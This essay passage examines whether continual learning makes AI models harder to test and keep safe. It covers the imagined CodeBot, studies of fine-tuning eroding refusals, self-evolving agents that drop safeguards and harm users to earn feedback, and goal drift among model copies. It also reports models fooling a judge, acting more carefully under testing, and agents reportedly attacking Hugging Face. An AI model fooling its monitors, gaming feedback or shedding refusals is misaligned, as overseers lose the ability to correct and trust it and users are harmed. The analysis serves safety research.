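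A system in a completely new field also has nobody to imitate. It can learn facts by checking its predictions, but it can't learn what to aim for from facts alone. Byrnes expects it to learn how to act mostly from what succeeds, and so to become increasingly ruthless about getting results.

Developers could have a separate model with fixed weights judge the system's behaviour and correct it. Byrnes doesn't think this would work for long. If the corrections were strong, the system would learn to fool the judge, and if they were weak, it would gradually drift too far for them to correct.

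One critic replies that people learn all their lives without becoming ruthless, because they interpret their experiences in light of values they already hold. A machine might do the same, checking each change against its existing character. This is a reasonable hope, and learning needn't destroy good values. But people also have social instincts that push them back towards caring about others, and nobody has shown that character training gives a machine anything as durable. Both sides are arguing about a system that doesn't exist, and Byrnes doubts that a language model could ever become one.

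If fixed models are enough for AGI, developers could get most of its benefits without building the continually learning systems Byrnes fears most. That would improve safety, but it wouldn't make fixed models safe, since OpenAI's agents learned their bad behavior in ordinary training, before the evaluation began. Byrnes can be right about which danger is worst while the others remain serious.

### From "not AGI" to "not dangerous"

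Whether a system that can't learn counts as AGI depends on the definition. Under the one proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that can't store new memories scores at most 90%, so it isn't AGI. Under a performance definition, it might be. People who doubt that AGI is near may be tempted to conclude that a system that can't learn isn't AGI and therefore isn't dangerous.

A system can be dangerous without being AGI. One that scored zero on memory and perfectly on everything else would still be a superb programmer, and it could use that skill to break into a hospital's computers. Carlsmith avoids making AGI one of his conditions because he thinks less general systems could be dangerous enough. A system good only at hacking could copy itself widely, one good only at persuasion could swing an election, and one good only at biology could design a virus. The harm in these examples comes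 from how well the system performs tasks rather than how well it learns them, and Carlsmith complains that the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI mixes up the two.

Replacing "AGI" with a particular danger could repair the argument for some dangers. An AI that can't learn can't pool the experience of 10,000 jobs in its weights, but it could still break into another company, as OpenAI's agents probably showed in July.

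Even the sound version of the argument holds only while the system doesn't change. Seth Herd's essay *Real AGI*, which makes learning part of the definition of AGI, calls it wishful thinking to hope that AI will stay incomplete, because each missing ability would make the product more useful. One reader adds that a developer who leaves out the dangerous parts can't stop other developers from building them. A company that relies on its model's inability to learn would therefore have to reassess the danger whenever somebody gave the model a better memory, connected it to more copies of itself or replaced it with a new version.

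## Is a fixed model easier to test for safety than one that keeps learning?

A fixed model is easier to test in one respect. Its developer chooses when to replace it or give it a better memory, and can test the new version first. If a model changes its own weights during use, nobody can test each change before it takes effect. But many fixed models now come with notes that grow during use, which can change their behavior after testing. A fixed model also can't learn from the mistakes that people find after its release.

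### Testing the model that people will use

To check a model for dangerous abilities, a government institute receives it from the developer, tests it and writes a report. The developer then releases the model or holds it back. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, this works because users get the same model that the institute tested. The report stays valid until the developer releases a new version, which the institute can also test.

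According to *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), this practice assumes that a model will behave next month as it does today, and that it behaves the same way for every user. Developers rely on the same assumptions after release, because they tune their filters and monitors on the released version. If the model later starts to fail in a new way, those monitors may miss it.

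Fixed weights also let testers add new results to old ones. Suppose testers send a model n harmful requests, chosen at random from the kind it will face, and it refuses them all. If p is its chance of complying with one such request, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. After 3,000 refusals, testers can be fairly confident that the model complies with fewer than one in 1,000 such requests. Another 3,000 refusals next month would lower that limit to one in 2,000, but only if the weights are still the same, because the first 3,000 results were measured on those weights.

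Fixing a model's weights keeps its test results from going out of date, but the tests can still be inadequate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face probably had fixed weights, and they still surprised OpenAI. AI products are also rarely as fixed as an airliner's software, which engineers freeze after certification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that AI developers keep fine-tuning and retraining their systems and connecting them to more tools.

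### Six months with a coding assistant

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. Before its release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. Once released, CodeBot updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

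Some of those users are security researchers, who have good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities. CodeBot learns from them and gets better at breaking into software, though nobody intended it to, so the testers' finding that its abilities were limited is now out of date.

CodeBot's refusals may weaken too. When it refuses a request, some users say they are professionals testing their own systems, and most of them are telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction will learn to give in. Suppose 1,000 users a week push back and 950 of them are honest. Giving in every time satisfies all 1,000, so training reinforces this behaviour, even though it helps 50 attackers a week. This can happen without anyone trying to corrupt the learning process.

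CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more carefully when it sees them. This is a weaker argument against continual learning, because a fixed model can learn the same behaviour in training.

Testers could keep checking a model after release as it learns. Chan, an AI researcher, warns in her keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model might adapt to tests it meets repeatedly, especially if it also learns from the results. Testers could avoid this by using a copy with its learning switched off, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose. The cost of repeated testing is harder to avoid. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce a total of 720,000 new versions a day. She considers current tests too expensive to run continually.

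### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

CodeBot is a thought experiment, but researchers have seen ordinary training weaken a real model's refusals. In a passage that Chan quotes, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets could "inadvertently degrade the safety alignment" of language models.

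This looks like another case of catastrophic forgetting. A company's ledgers contain no requests that a model should refuse, so training on them doesn't penalise a model that stops refusing such requests.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same problem with even less suspicious data. Fine-tuning on a set of school maths problems made two models, with 2 billion and 8 billion weights, substantially less safe, though harmful training data did more damage. A training method designed to protect the structure behind refusals preserved much more of the models' safety, and they still did well at maths.

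Models that process audio have the same weakness. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning suppressed these models' refusals but left their ability to detect harm intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that fine-tuning text models disrupts an output-side mechanism that produces refusals. If this is right, the model may still recognise a harmful request but no longer refuse it. That would also explain why safety training can be recovered after such damage.

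In these experiments, a person chose the training data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that train themselves, which is closer to continual learning. In one method, a model invents coding tasks, tries to solve them and learns from the results. The researchers measured safety every 10 steps over 200 steps of this training, and it trended clearly downward. Before training itself, another agent, which operates a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterward, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

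These studies show that safety training can wear away unless the developer works to preserve it, but not that a continual learner must lose it. Many of the models are small, and most of the training included nothing to protect safety. A developer could use replay to include examples of refusals in every update.

### How learning could change a model's goals

A continual learner's goals might also change. Subramani and colleagues describe three ways this could happen in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay in their series.

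One problem with continual learning is that the developer no longer chooses the training data. A lab can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour before release, but a model that keeps learning afterwards trains on whatever its job rewards. The essay compares this to people at work. Staff whose firm rewards billable hours may become less honest about their time, and salespeople often become more manipulative. Likewise, if a company rewarded its AI bookkeeper for low tax bills, the bookkeeper might learn to bend the rules.

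A model could also think about its goals and keep its conclusions. For example, a model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will find that these aims sometimes conflict, and may decide that one outranks the others. A model without memory loses that decision when the session ends, but a continual learner can save it. Over time, the learner might replace many particular values with one simple principle, as some people do when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism, which aims to maximise welfare. Richard Ngo calls this value systematization. Subramani and colleagues think the results could be good or atrocious and would be hard to predict. They acknowledge that other researchers disagree about what would trigger the process.

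Finally, copies of a model could pass goals to one another through shared notes or shared weight updates. Alex Mallen argues that goals that involve gaining long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give each copy a reason to shape later ones. This already happens indirectly, as some chatbot personas have persuaded users to share text that brings out the same persona in other people's chats.

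Most of this is conjecture, but in the attack on Hugging Face, messages drew some agents away from their own tasks, which offers some support for the idea that goals can spread through shared text.

Subramani and colleagues consider all these risks much more severe if updates are unbounded and opaque. Unbounded updates let a model drift arbitrarily far from the version testers examined, and opaque updates can't be read by people. A short notes file is bounded and readable, but nightly changes to billions of weights may be unbounded and opaque.

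### When safety measures no longer come last

A developer can currently apply its safety measures last, because a released model's weights don't change. Subramani and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage of safety measures and expect continual learning to end it.

Continual learning could undermine data filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous material, such as instructions for making biological weapons, from the training data. A user can still show such material to a fixed model, but the model can absorb only so much of it in one session, whereas a continual learner could absorb it over months. An attacker could also supply it piece by piece, so that no single piece looked suspicious. Developers who let customers fine-tune a model today can at least check the whole dataset first.

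*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) states that a certificate for a system's current policy, the rule that determines what it does, doesn't cover the learner that will produce every later policy. Testers would therefore have to examine how the system learns as well as how it behaves.

### Fixed weights and a growing notes file

The bookkeeper's weights stay fixed, but its notes grow all year. A test in January measures how the system responds with an empty notes file. The result may not hold for the system in December, though it still holds for the January version, which the company can restore by deleting the notes.

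Shao and colleagues found that notes can make a large difference. They had a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had learned. They then tested its response to harmful coding requests with and without those strategies in its context window:

| | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Without the strategies | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With the strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |

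In the other 25% of cases with the strategies, the agent presumably tried to comply and failed. Its weights never changed, so retesting the weights alone would have found no problem.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues tested leading models from 2025 on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They gave the models records of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback before, even though it harmed the user or the business. When a user had been shot, one medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the records to test for this problem, so 60% isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in practice. They report similar results in simulated conversations.

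People can at least read plain-language notes. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that this lets them monitor an agent's learning and intervene, and reports cases of reward hacking during that learning. But a reviewer has to know what to look for. The strategies in the coding experiment came from repairing software and might well have looked harmless to a reviewer, yet they cut refusals nearly in half.

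It is safer to test the system in the form people use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends testing whole histories of use, with different memory settings, pauses between sessions and changes of topic. The bookkeeper's employer could copy the whole system every month, including its notes, and give each copy the same set of risky requests.

Pacchiardi and colleagues want testers to go further and put systems through long periods of simulated use before release, then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed system will change. This plan could fail if small differences between systems grow quickly, as they do in the weather. If a difference doubled every week, one of 0.1% would reach 100% in about ten weeks. The plan could also fail if a system can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour and the simulations never reach the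 dangerous one. Nobody yet knows how common these problems are in AI systems that learn.

### What a fixed model can't put right

Fixed models have safety problems of their own. They can't learn from users' corrections, and because every copy has the same flaws, an attacker who finds a way around one copy's refusals can try it on all the others.

Developers might be able to repair a continual learner much faster than a fixed one. If it misbehaved in an untested situation, they could retrain it at once. Subramani and colleagues think this could be more robust than the usual fix of changing the model's instructions. They also suggest that a lab could add a little character training every day, and that an honest model with a detailed memory could better explain its past actions. But they aren't sure that a method that teaches new skills well will also correct behaviour well.

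Whether fast repair makes up for frequent change depends on how quickly people notice problems. In an invented example, a developer replaces a fixed model 12 times a year. Each release has a 2% chance of a serious new flaw, which lasts 30 days, until the next release. A continual learner updates daily with lighter testing. Each update has a 0.5% chance of introducing a serious flaw, which the developer finds and fixes in three days. The expected time with a serious flaw is then roughly:

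- Fixed model: 12 × 0.02 × 30 ≈ 7 days a year
- Continual learner: 365 × 0.005 × 3 ≈ 5 days a year

If the developer took 30 days to notice and fix the learner's flaws, the second figure would rise to about 55 days. People tend to be slow to notice gradual changes, such as CodeBot's weakening refusals.

Some proposals would let a model keep learning without making safety tests useless. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests retesting a model automatically once it has drifted a set distance from the tested version, and keeping safety behaviour in a separate part of the model that doesn't change. It acknowledges that neither idea is fully developed. Chan suggests testing for consistency instead of a fixed answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change.

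Some people who build systems that learn want a person to stay involved. The researchers whose model edited its own weights ask for human approval of every model made this way, The Rio Times reports. A founder of Trajectory, a start-up that retrains companies' models on user feedback, told TechCrunch that human involvement makes its approach safer than fully autonomous self-improvement, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but human approval would at least give someone a chance to test the model before release.

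### How EU law treats systems that keep learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative claims that current rules, including the EU AI Act, assume that developers finish a product before people use it. The Act's text only partly supports this claim. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the Act has specific rules for high-risk systems that keep learning.

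High-risk systems include software that companies use to rank job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, in a procedure called a conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, a change doesn't count as one if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the rule, adds that the first assessment must have covered the change.

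Suppose the provider of a recruitment tool documents that the tool will adjust its rankings monthly, based on which recruits do well, and sets limits on how far the tool's accuracy and its treatment of men and women may change. Learning within those limits probably wouldn't require a new assessment. If the tool began to infer applicants' health from gaps in their employment, the exemption wouldn't apply, and the provider would need a new assessment if the change affected the tool's compliance with the Act.

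The Act therefore allows providers to sell a system that will keep changing if they can specify in advance how it will change. It also requires them to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Both seem workable for a narrow tool, but much harder for a general model that learns from millions of conversations. CodeBot's developer didn't plan for its refusals to weaken, and might not notice when they did. The Act does address learning after release, contrary to the Initiative's claim, but the Initiative is right that it relies heavily on the first assessment. These rules have also had little practical testing. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

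The Act's exemption refers to AI *systems* that continue to learn, and doesn't mention weights. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could cover a fixed model that acts differently because of notes it has saved. If regulators read it that way, the provider of a recruitment tool with a growing memory would have to predict how that memory might change the tool's decisions, even if the weights never change.
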